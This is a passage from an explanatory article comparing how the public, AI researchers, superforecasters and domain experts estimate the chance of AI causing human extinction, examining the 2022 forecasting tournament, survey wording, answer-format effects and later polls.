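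When YouGov gave Britons a ready-made list of causes in 2023, about 17 percent picked AI. Most people seem to have chosen only two causes from that list, whereas most wrote down three for Elsey and Moss, which should have lowered AI's share in the YouGov poll. Seeing AI listed therefore appears to raise its share quite a lot. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may find the idea plausible only once somebody mentions it, or may think of it themselves but worry about looking silly.

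These percentages don't measure how likely respondents thought each cause was to end humanity. A person who gives AI a 10 percent chance of doing so would leave it off the list if three other causes seemed more likely. The results do suggest that few members of the public think of extinction from AI unprompted, and the University College London survey suggests much the same about the researchers it polled.

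### Questions taken from researcher surveys

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked the public a version of the researchers' question about long-run effects in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). YouGov interviewed 2,000 US adults for the survey in June 2018. Respondents read a definition of high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. They then chose the overall long-run impact they expected it to have on humanity from five options, which closely follow those in the first ESPAI (2016).

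| Outcome | Share of Americans choosing it, 2018 | Researchers' median probability, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 5% | 20% |
| On balance good | 21% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 22% | 10% |
| Extremely bad, possibly human extinction | 12% | 5% |
| Don't know | 18% | Not offered |

The public's 12 percent and the researchers' 5 percent in the "extremely bad" row measure different things. Each member of the public picked one outcome, while the researchers divided 100 percent among all five. Someone who gave "extremely bad" a 5 percent chance would be recorded as 5 percent in the researchers' column, but as a vote for some other outcome in the public's. If members of the public picked the outcome they thought most probable, the 12 percent who picked "extremely bad" must have given it at least a 20 percent chance, since there were five outcomes. The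 public's mean probability would then be at least about 2.4 percent, and could be several times higher.

Expectations of good and bad outcomes allow a fairer comparison, because both surveys' figures are shares of people. Among the public, 34 percent expected a bad outcome and 26 percent a good one. Among the researchers in 2023, 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The surveys were five years apart, which weakens the comparison, but the difference is large. It suggests that the public's higher extinction estimates are part of a more pessimistic view of advanced AI in general. If so, clarifying what "extinction" means would probably not close the gap.

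Kestin and Soares stayed even closer to the researchers' wording when they surveyed 89 people at Harvard. The median estimate before the talk was in the 40 to 60 percent range. They acknowledge four differences from the ESPAI, and the self-selected audience is probably the most important.

They also asked the audience whether they agreed with the CAIS statement, which gives some idea of how unusual the audience was. Before the talk 93 percent agreed, compared with 70 percent in a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters for the AI Policy Institute and about 40 percent in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates. Given the undergraduates' low figure, the audience's views are unlikely to just reflect those of people around Harvard. More probably, people who attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are already worried. The comparison is rough, since Elsey and Moss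 found 59 percent agreement with the same statement among US adults in June 2023, 11 points less than YouGov found among voters a month later.

The added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded" could also have raised the answers considerably. Suppose a person gives a 50 percent chance of disaster if nobody restrains the companies and 10 percent if governments step in, and thinks the two equally likely. That person should answer 50 percent to Kestin and Soares's question but 30 percent to the ESPAI's.

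The labels on the answer ranges may have raised the answers further. The 5–20 percent range was labelled "unlikely" and the 20–40 percent range "possible but unlikely", so a person who went by the words and chose the second would count as 30 percent in the mean. Four of the seven ranges lay at 40 percent or above, which might also have suggested that such answers are normal. The researchers' median of 5 percent would have fallen on the border between the two lowest ranges. But the coarseness of the ranges can't explain the whole difference. Some 57 percent of the audience chose a range that starts at 40 percent or higher, so the median would still be at least 40 percent if everyone had meant the lowest number in their range.

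People also may not have held these views firmly, since only 17 percent were very or completely confident in their estimate before the event. The audience wasn't a cross-section of the public either. Of the 89 people, 25 were students, academics or university staff, and ten described their knowledge of the arguments about AI risk as "expert level". So this study is a poor guide to public opinion, even though its wording is the closest to the researchers'. The Rethink Priorities survey is a better one because its sample was much broader, though its question was less similar.

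### The date of the question

YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". As Rethink Priorities points out, "concerned" might refer to how probable people think the outcome is, how bad it would be or how anxious they feel, so the answers can't be turned into a probability. They still show how much the survey date can matter.

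In its 2023 poll of 20,810 adults, YouGov found 46 percent very or somewhat concerned. By the end of 2024 the share had fallen to 36 percent, according to MarketingProfs, but it rose again in YouGov's polling after March 2025. The ten-point drop is more than sampling error would normally produce in surveys of this size, and it happened while AI systems improved a great deal. Comparing the public in 2024 with researchers in 2023 would have made the two groups look closer than they were in 2023.

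This problem is worse for the Politico poll. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Coxon's post drew over 110 million views. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress, and the heads of several rival companies endorsed it. Public First began interviewing people for the poll on 13 September.

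Politico's respondents answered just after several days of news in which people who build AI said it might kill everyone. The researchers in the 2023 ESPAI, the forecasters in the 2022 tournament and the LEAP panel in its May and June 2026 wave had not seen that news when they answered. It may explain part of any difference between the 63 percent and these groups' views.

It is unclear how large a part the week's news played. SmarterArticles writes that the week "did move the numbers", but gives no earlier reading of the same question. Yahoo's 53 percent can't serve as one, because its question and answer options were different. Some evidence suggests that this wasn't purely a temporary panic. Eleven months earlier, 20 percent of Yahoo's respondents already thought it very likely that AI would destroy humanity. And about a quarter of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders issue such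 warnings to make their products look powerful or important, so the news did not persuade everyone.

The dispute may have a longer-lasting effect on surveys that ask for a percentage. Before September 2026, most Americans had probably never heard anyone put a number on the risk of extinction. Since then, news reports have repeated Hubinger's "over 10 percent", along with 10 to 20 percent from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, and up to 20 percent from Elon Musk. People with no estimate of their own could easily repeat one of these. The public's median might then settle between 10 and 20 percent, about where Rethink Priorities found it in 2023, but this time because people remember a number from the news.

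## What did the 2022 tournament find when three groups got the same questions?

The Forecasting Research Institute used its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and an accompanying public survey to ask superforecasters, AI experts and college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 0.38 percent among superforecasters, 2 percent among college graduates and 3 percent among AI experts.

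Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, had not expected the public's answers to fall between those of the other two groups. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he said his first thought was that the institute could have just asked random people on the internet.

In the same survey, the public's median forecast for human extinction from any cause was 5 percent. The superforecasters' median on that question was 1 percent and the experts' was 6 percent. These figures are easy to confuse with the forecasts for AI. Later in the interview, Karger himself, speaking from memory, gave 6 and 1 percent as the AI forecasts.

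### Recruiting the forecasters

Karger and Philip Tetlock applied for funding in the summer of 2021. They had found no systematic survey of long-term risks to humanity, and the most quoted numbers were the philosopher Toby Ord's personal estimates in his book *The Precipice*. They then spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from AI having some bad effect to AI killing everyone.

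The organisers recruited 89 superforecasters through personal messages and a forum where superforecasters coordinate their work. Experts were harder to find, and the organisers wrote to university departments, company laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. One advertisement, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the effective altruism movement's discussion forum. In it, the organisers asked applicants to give their views on existential risk when they signed up.

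About 500 people applied. Analysts screened them by publications and work history, and the team accepted 80: 32 experts on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run risks in general. AI experts got the most places because more questions were about AI than any other topic. Karger calls the group a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the project, and does not claim they represent experts in general.

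### Four months of forecasting

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 in four stages. Participants first made forecasts on their own. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, which discussed the questions again. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts, and its members could update their own one last time.

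At every stage, participants gave a number and a written explanation, and they wrote more than five million words in all. Everyone, whatever their field, had to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe, along with a random selection of shorter-term questions on subjects such as AI progress and the future of democracy.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, this design was meant to bring the groups to agreement by combining experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill. That mostly didn't happen. In the initial private forecasts, the median probability of AI extinction by 2100 was 6 percent among AI experts and 0.5 percent among superforecasters. By the end, the medians were 3 and 0.38 percent. The gap shrank from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve.

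Karger puts little weight even on this amount of convergence. The change was statistically significant assuming the forecasts were independent, but people who argue in teams influence each other. AI was also in the news that summer, so some experts may have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the version published in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views.

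The quality of the arguments varied a lot. Some exchanges were very good, while others felt to Karger like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. He also recalls experts basing their forecasts on Ord's book and superforecasters replying that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence, after which neither side made progress.

Several participants described their experience in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. His teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another wanted to set up calls because he doubted that such complicated subjects could be discussed well in comment threads. Months of written argument did not lead the groups to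 agree, but a better format might have done more.

### How to reward a forecast about 2100

The organisers set money aside and promised accuracy bonuses for questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030. For questions with later dates, they used reciprocal scoring, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, the proposal behind the tournament, had recommended.

For each long-run question, participants gave their own probability and predicted the superforecasters' and the experts' answers. Suppose a participant puts the risk of AI extinction at 10 percent, and predicts 0.5 percent for the superforecasters and 4 percent for the AI experts. She scores well if those groups' medians turn out to be 0.38 and 3 percent. Her own 10 percent doesn't affect her score, so she gains nothing by lowering it.

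The widely quoted medians of 0.38 and 3 percent come from participants' own beliefs, which the organisers did not directly reward. The scoring rule is therefore less likely to have pushed people's stated beliefs towards the crowd, but the incentives were also weaker than descriptions of the tournament sometimes suggest.

A prediction about other people's opinions may serve as a forecast of the world if those people are careful and trying to get the answer right. The idea is that the best way to predict their answer is to work out what the evidence supports. Karger stresses that the choice of group matters. Someone predicting what a random New Yorker would say about a complicated topic might just answer 50 percent.

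Karger and his colleagues found some experimental support for the method. They divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups of 500 and gave them questions that would soon resolve. One group had no incentive to be accurate, another earned money for accuracy, and the last earned money for matching what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid one, but nobody can run the same check on questions about 2100.

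In the tournament, participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts, a skill measured by reciprocal scoring, gave lower estimates of the risk. The median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088 percent among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 0.24 percent among the top fifth of AI experts. Karger and colleagues also report that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were.

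This is at most a weak reason to trust the lower numbers. The best fifth of AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters did better at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and both groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so they may know what their friends think.

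### The definitions and the medians

For the extinction question, participants estimated the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The catastrophe question covered the same dates but had a lower threshold, the death of at least 10 percent of humanity.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
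| AI extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | College graduates (several hundred) | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |
| AI extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' by 2030, 37 times by 2050 and 8 times by 2100. In percentage points, however, the gap grows from 0.02 to 2.6. Karger thinks ratios matter more for a cost-benefit calculation, because a probability eight times as high makes the expected damage eight times as large. Percentage points matter more to someone who wants to get the risk below a fixed level, such as 1 percent.

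The experts and the superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004 percent, so the experts did not give higher numbers for everything. Karger had wondered beforehand whether experts were worse at handling small probabilities in general, and this result counts against that. But forecasters can start from millions of years of data on asteroids, and they have nothing similar for AI.

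The groups also agreed more on what to do than on how likely disaster is. Organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, and both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks, superforecasters gave nuclear weapons slightly more than AI in their final answers.

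The main questions let participants make their own assumptions about AI progress. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked them to suppose that artificial general intelligence had arisen by 2070. They defined this as AI that can cheaply replace human labour, or that transforms the world as profoundly as such AI would. On that assumption, superforecasters gave a median of 1 percent for extinction by 2100 and AI experts gave 6 percent. Hadshar compares these with the 0.225 and 2 percent that the same respondents had given in the tournament for extinction from AI.

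That comparison is also imperfect because the follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked about "human extinction" without saying that AI had to be the cause. In the main tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was 1 percent, without any assumption about AI, so a good part of the apparent increase might come from the wider question. The 3 percent that superforecasters gave for extinction by 2200 on the same assumption about AI has the same ambiguity.

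### The public sample

The institute recruited several hundred people through Prolific, the paid-survey website that Rethink Priorities also used in 2023. According to Bridget Williams, who wrote up the tournament's more general questions with the institute, they were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. They received some of the tournament's questions, including those on AI extinction and total extinction, and did not have to explain their answers.

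At first, respondents gave percentages without seeing any examples of rare events. When the institute later showed the same people a list of such examples and asked for odds, their median for AI extinction fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million.

Some of their other answers make it doubtful that the 2 percent was a considered view. Their median forecast for the year of human extinction was 2500, and their median for the number of people still to be born was 9 billion. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, that many births would take only about 70 years. The two medians may not match any one person's answers, but Williams also thinks 9 billion is too low even if humanity ends in 2500. The superforecasters expected 500 billion more births and extinction in the year 15,000, and the experts expected 135 billion births and extinction in 6261. The graduates may have guessed each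 answer separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that they were also much less accurate than the tournament's participants on short-run questions that have since resolved.

The 2 percent also differs sharply from the 15 percent that Rethink Priorities found in June 2023. Both surveys asked for a percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Several things might account for the difference:

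- Rethink Priorities' respondents had probably just read the Center for AI Safety's statement.
- They answered after half a year of publicity about ChatGPT.
- The institute's sample consisted of graduates, while Rethink Priorities adjusted its results to match all US adults.
- The institute asked about three dates and several risks. Someone who has just given a tiny number for 2030, or has to think about nuclear war as well, may be more careful with the number for AI in 2100.

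It is hard to say how much each of these contributed. But the two public medians differ by a factor of more than seven, while the graduates and the tournament's AI experts differ by a factor of one and a half. Whether the public looks more or less worried than AI experts therefore depends on which public survey is used. The institute's survey is easier to compare with the tournament because it used the same question, though Rethink Priorities' survey is a better guide to what US adults in general would have said in 2023.

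### What was still different between the groups

The three groups got identically worded questions, but only the superforecasters and experts discussed them for months and competed for prizes.

Using the forecasts from the start of the tournament removes one of these differences, because participants made them privately, before any discussion. The median was 0.5 percent for superforecasters and 6 percent for AI experts, compared with the public's 2 percent. The three groups are in the same order as at the end of the tournament, so discussion didn't put the public in the middle. If anything, discussion brought the AI experts' median closer to the public's figure.

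The other differences are harder to remove. Tournament participants had agreed to four months of forecasting and had to justify each number, so even in the first week they probably took more care than people who took a survey for a small payment. The survey sample was also not representative of the public in either country. Restricting it to graduates makes it more like the other two groups, which helps isolate the effect of expertise, but it makes the 2 percent a poor estimate of what the whole population thinks.

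### Three percent against 0.38

The researchers' 5 percent and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent are answers to different questions, though articles about AI risk often present them as answers to the same one. The researchers' figure includes disempowerment, mostly has no time limit and dates from a year later.

The tournament's AI experts answered the same question as the superforecasters, at the same time and in the same format. Their median was 3 percent, which is 2.6 percentage points above the superforecasters' median and about 8 times as high. The usual comparison gives a gap of 4.6 points and a ratio of about 13, so the disagreement is smaller than that comparison implies, but still large.

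The 3 percent figure comes from the right question, but only 29 experts answered it, and the organisers recruited them partly through circles that worry about AI. The 5 percent figure comes from a much larger and broader sample of experts, but they answered a different question. Some of the difference between the two figures may therefore come from who answered rather than from what they were asked.

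### Were the experts unusually worried people?

According to the tournament report, as quoted in reader comments on the institute's announcement, about 42 percent of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. A critic can reasonably suspect that the groups' forecasts differ partly because more of the experts are involved in the movement.

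A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the 42 percent also applied to the 29 AI experts, about 12 of them had been to a meetup. If all 12 gave answers above the group's median, removing them would make the ninth-lowest of the original 29 answers the new median. Apart from two very low answers, the AI experts' answers were spread fairly evenly from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty, counting each tenfold increase as an equal step, so the ninth-lowest was probably below 1 percent, not far above the superforecasters' 0.38 percent.

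That is the worst case, and the truth is probably much less extreme, because some people who attend such meetups are sceptical about AI risk and some who don't attend are worried about it. Karger replies that the experts' forecasts resemble those in earlier surveys of experts. The researcher survey partly supports him, because its respondents weren't selected for an interest in effective altruism and their median answer to a broader question was also a few percent.

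Selection may also have worked in the other direction. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts stayed away because they would rather spend 50 hours reducing the risks than forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they did not want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. If many others felt the same, the superforecasters who joined were more worried than superforecasters in general, and the real gap between the groups would be wider than the tournament found.

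A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement offers a subtler version of the objection. Forecasting tournaments are a normal hobby for superforecasters but a strange commitment for a busy specialist, so the experts who agreed may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity this century. The commenter suggests giving all participants a personality test and inviting academics who don't work on existential risk as a comparison group. They would be a better comparison than the people recruited through Prolific, because they would have made the same odd decision to take part.

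### How much did dropping out matter?

The same commenter points to the dropout rates, which were 51 percent for experts and 19 percent for superforecasters. If the experts who left were less or more worried than those who stayed, a median based only on those who stayed would be skewed.

The final medians do not seem to have this problem in its simplest form. With a dropout rate of 19 percent, about 17 of the 89 superforecasters left early, but their AI extinction median covers 88 of the 89, so it must include forecasts from people who had left. The experts' median presumably does too, since it covers 29 of the 32 who specialised in AI. The dropouts missed the chance to revise their numbers after more discussion.

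Karger accepts that the dropouts are a big problem for measuring how far people changed their minds. If half of the experts were not there to be persuaded, the final numbers may understate how much a full tournament would have changed people's forecasts. He is less worried about the medians, because the participants who stayed moved little and he thinks those who left would probably have moved little too. For a later study of nuclear risk, the institute surveyed experts instead of running a four-month tournament, partly to avoid losing participants again.

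### The spread within each group

The disagreement between the groups is small compared with the disagreement within them. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (2024), Grilo analysed all 163 forecasts that participants made of AI extinction by 2100. He expressed them as yearly risks. Converted back to risks by 2100, his figures put 5 percent of the nonzero forecasts below about 1 in a million and another 5 percent above about 37 percent. The higher value is about 400,000 times the lower one, while the experts' median is only eight times the superforecasters'.

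Seven people answered exactly zero, six of them superforecasters. Grilo considers a forecast of zero unreasonable because nobody can be completely sure that humanity will survive, but he supposes these people meant an extremely small number. The other answers ranged from about 1 in 100 billion to about 92 percent.

This spread makes it misleading to say that superforecasters "think" the risk is 0.38 percent. Half of them gave less than that, many far less. A superforecaster picked at random might well give a number a thousand times smaller. The AI experts disagreed with each other even more about nearer dates, and their forecasts for 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude.

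The few zeros and near-certainties hardly affect the medians. The small number of AI experts is a bigger weakness of the comparison between groups. If the 29 were a random sample of a larger population of AI experts, that population's median could plausibly lie anywhere between the ninth-lowest and twenty-first-lowest of their answers. Because the answers were so widely spread, that range probably runs from somewhat below 1 percent to more than 10 percent. The superforecasters' median is much more certain because there were three times as many of them. The tournament therefore provides good evidence that its AI experts were more worried than its superforecasters, but the factor of eight is only a rough estimate.

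The institute released the tournament's results as a working paper in 2023. The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, published two assessments of it, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). The Unjournal later used Anthropic's model Claude to compare the working paper with the 2025 journal article. According to this comparison, some of the revisions may reflect the evaluators' comments, but Karger and colleagues did not add the further statistical measures and tests the evaluators wanted. The Unjournal acknowledges that Claude or the evaluators may have been wrong, or that the suggested changes may not have been warranted.

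## How far does the answer format move the public's estimate?

The college graduates' median fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million when the answer format changed. If the superforecasters' and AI experts' answers are equally sensitive to format, the absolute numbers mean little for any of the three groups. But if only the public's answers are that sensitive, whether its estimate falls between those of the other two groups depends on the format.

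### The two layouts

According to the tournament report, 912 college graduates in the first survey gave the chances of extinction from AI and from any cause as percentages.

In the follow-up, respondents read ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in a "1-in-X chance" of each outcome.

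| Risk by 2100 | Median as a percentage, no examples | Median as "1 in X", with examples | First median divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Both medians fell by nearly six orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Karger confirms both pairs of figures in Rodriguez and Harris's interview.

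Within each row, the public's median in percentages is about five times the superforecasters'. That gap is much smaller than the factor of 600,000 between two answers from the same people. Dividing the public's 5 percent by the superforecasters' 0.38 percent gives 13, but that mixes the two rows, because the 0.38 percent covers only AI.

Ordinary margins of error account for chance in who took part, but not for how the same people would have answered in a different answer format. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed how narrow the margins were for extinction from any cause. The upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval around each median was only two to five times the lower end, depending on the group of forecasters.

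The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 6,000 times a person's chance of dying from lightning in the first survey, and a hundredth of that chance in the second. It is hard to believe that so many people changed their minds about AI that much after reading a list of examples that taught them nothing about it.

### Two changes at once

The follow-up replaced percentages with odds and also added the examples, and either change could have lowered the answers.

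One commenter on the announcement expects the choice between odds and percentages to matter even with very few examples. People mostly see odds used for very unlikely events, such as winning the lottery, and percentages used for events like elections, where the chances usually lie between 5 and 95 percent. To this commenter, a 0.1 percent chance of extinction feels low and a 1 in 1,000 chance feels high, although the two are equal. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might therefore give very different estimates in the two formats.

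While Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she was asked on a *New York Times* podcast for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. As Karger remembers it, she said that she had to be an optimist, and then gave a figure of about 15 percent. That was also the public's median in Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, so some respondents who gave similar figures may also have meant "fairly unlikely".

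College graduates gave small numbers even when they answered in percentages. In the first survey, their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.001 percent, or 1 in 100,000. In the follow-up, they gave 1 in 30 million for extinction by 2100, which is 300 times lower. The risk by 2100 can't be smaller than the risk by 2030, because the period to 2100 includes the years to 2030. At least one of the formats must have produced answers that many respondents would not defend if they saw both side by side.

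Karger's team later found more direct evidence that the examples matter. When they gave the public a list without the rarest examples, several respondents chose the lowest number left on it. Karger thinks these people may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may pick the lowest number to say that they think the risk is very low. In the second case, 1 in 30 million is no more a considered estimate than 2 percent was.

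Examples can also raise people's answers. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely a person in the United States is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. When he told her the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of roughly 1 in 50,000. This was only one person answering one question. Karger expects examples to help on average but says he doesn't know whether they do.

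Even if the list's examples help people estimate deaths from stings, they may not help with AI. Rodriguez could reason that allergies to stings probably kill more people than lightning does. A respondent trying to place extinction from AI between a coin toss and a newborn's chance of becoming president has no similar knowledge to use, and may just be copying the list's scale.

Asking the same question twice could itself change people's answers. Those who see it again below a list of very rare events might conclude that the researchers thought their first answers were too high.

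### An experiment that would separate them

A researcher could separate the unit from the examples by randomly giving new respondents one of four versions:

- percentages with common examples
- percentages with rare examples
- odds with common examples
- odds with rare examples

Each person would answer once, in either percentages or odds, with one of two lists of examples. Comparing percentages with odds under the same list would show the effect of the unit, and comparing the two lists within one unit would show the effect of the examples. If odds lowered the median by a factor of 100 with either list, and rare examples lowered it by a factor of 6,000 in either unit, the two effects multiplied together would account for the whole 600,000-fold drop. Two more groups that saw no examples would allow a comparison with the original survey.

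A commenter on the institute's announcement proposed half of this experiment. One group would answer in percentages after seeing the rare examples rewritten as percentages, with 0.0003 percent for lightning and 0.00001 percent for the presidency. The other would answer in odds after seeing a list whose rarest event was dying in a car accident, at 1 in 100. Comparing the two groups would show whether the unit or the examples matter more, but not how much each matters, because the two versions differ in both, as the institute's did.

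Karger's shortened list kept the odds and changed only the examples, so it is in effect another part of the experiment. Nobody appears to have published the full version.

### Would experts and superforecasters move as far?

All three groups in the tournament's main comparison gave percentages, but a shared answer format makes the comparison fair only if it affects each group in about the same way.

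If asking for odds and giving examples of rare events divided everyone's answers by 1,000, the gap between the AI experts' median and the superforecasters' would shrink from 2.6 percentage points to 0.0026. The experts' median would still be eight times as high, so the conclusion that they are more worried would hold. If the format affects some groups more than others, the ratio changes too, and the groups' ranking may even reverse.

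The commenter who first raised the issue asked whether the high estimates of AI risk might be just an effect of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers one has just seen or has in mind. On this view, percentages anchor people to the range from 1 to 99, and examples of rare events anchor them to very small numbers. Experts and superforecasters might be anchored in the same way.

An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, said the team had thought a lot about framing effects when designing the tournament but had spent little time on this one, and that the size of the drop surprised them. The employee still expected the format to affect the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts had already formed considered views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to reasoning with probabilities.

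The commenter agreed that both groups would probably move less, and superforecasters least of all, but pointed out that "less than six orders of magnitude" can still be a large drop. If the superforecasters' answers dropped by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four, the employee would be right, but people would no longer quote a few percent as the expert view.

Those hypothetical numbers would also remove the disagreement between the two groups. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent would become about 1 in 260,000 and the AI experts' 3 percent would become about 1 in 330,000, so the experts would be slightly less worried than the superforecasters. The gap closes if the change of format lowers the experts' answers by a factor eight times as large as it does the superforecasters'. Eight is small compared with the factor of 600,000 by which the public's answers fell, though this is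 not a prediction.

The public's place in the ranking is even less certain. If superforecasters gave the same estimates in odds as in percentages, switching to odds would move the public's median from five times theirs to less than a hundred-thousandth of theirs. The finding that the public falls between the superforecasters and the experts therefore holds when people answer in percentages and see no examples. No one knows whether it holds for odds, because only the public has answered in that format.

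Some of the evidence supports the employee. When the Forecasting Research Institute later checked short-run forecasts, the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, roughly equivalent to the 3rd percentile. The public probably is worse, then, at handling probabilities. Superforecasters also used very small numbers without any help, such as their median of 0.0001 percent for extinction from AI by 2030. Those small numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because the college graduates wrote 0.001 percent for the same date and their answers for 2100 still fell sharply in the follow-up.

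The answer format may sway people with settled opinions less. That argument applies better to the tournament's experts than to the AI researchers who answered the ESPAI, few of whom had thought a great deal about the subject. If it is right, the format is more likely to have affected the researchers' 5 percent than the experts' 3 percent.

The answer format also affects experts' estimates. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), some AI researchers gave the year by which an AI milestone would have a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of happening, while others gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. The two formats are logically equivalent, but the two groups gave different forecasts. The experiment was about dates, so it can't show how much asking for odds would change an estimate of extinction.

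The tournament's participants also had reference points, in background material that listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI. Four of those estimates were exactly 5 percent, which may have kept some participants' answers closer to that figure. This can't fully explain the experts' answers, because the superforecasters had the same material and most of them ended up far below 5 percent.

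### Tests since the tournament

When Karger spoke to Rodriguez in 2024, the institute had not yet tried the examples on superforecasters or experts, though he said it might. No one appears to have published a later test on either group, so the disagreement between the commenter and the employee remains unresolved. Both expected a smaller effect than in the public, but there is no data on how much smaller.

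The institute started a larger project on forecasting low probabilities, led by Pavel Atanasov. It uses events whose frequency is roughly known, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges, so the researchers can check which way of asking produces the most accurate estimates. Karger said some ways were doing better than others, but only a few hundred people had taken part and he wasn't sure the result would last. He hoped to move gradually to less certain questions, such as a person's chance of being killed by lightning 50 years from now. No results appear to have come out since.

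If Atanasov's team finds that people are more accurate with odds and examples, that will be a reason to distrust the public's 2 percent. It won't show that 1 in 30 million is right, because nobody can check how well a method works on extinction. Somebody would also have to run the same experiment on AI experts and superforecasters to learn how the format affects the comparison between groups.

Forecasters' track records are a poor substitute. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the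 first would score better under a common scoring rule. If they forecast the same events, it would take about 100,000 by a rough calculation, which is still far more than any superforecaster has made.

So a superforecaster could have an excellent record and still overstate very small risks by a factor of several thousand. Narayanan and Kapoor aren't writing about percentages and odds, and they suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high for other reasons, such as who chooses to become a forecaster or an AI researcher. But their argument weakens one reply to the commenter, which is that superforecasters' proven accuracy shows that their small percentages are sound.

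The institute's check of short-run forecasts also can't show how asking for odds would have changed the forecasts, because every forecaster answered in the tournament's own format. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that then did not happen. This is consistent with forecasters giving such events too much probability, but the rule also did well on questions about things that change slowly.

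## What has the panel that questions all three groups found since 2025?

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey experts, superforecasters and the US public about once a month for at least three years. In its main survey on risk, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the public thought a deadly or very costly AI disaster much less likely than the other two groups did.

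LEAP does not appear to have asked about extinction itself in any of its first ten survey waves. The closest question is about an AI catastrophe, but the institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for it and omits those for the public and the superforecasters, which would be the most useful for comparing the groups. In a comment on the launch announcement, Connacher Murphy of the Forecasting Research Institute said that it usually studies risks in separate projects, for which it can recruit people who know each risk well.

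### Who answers the questions

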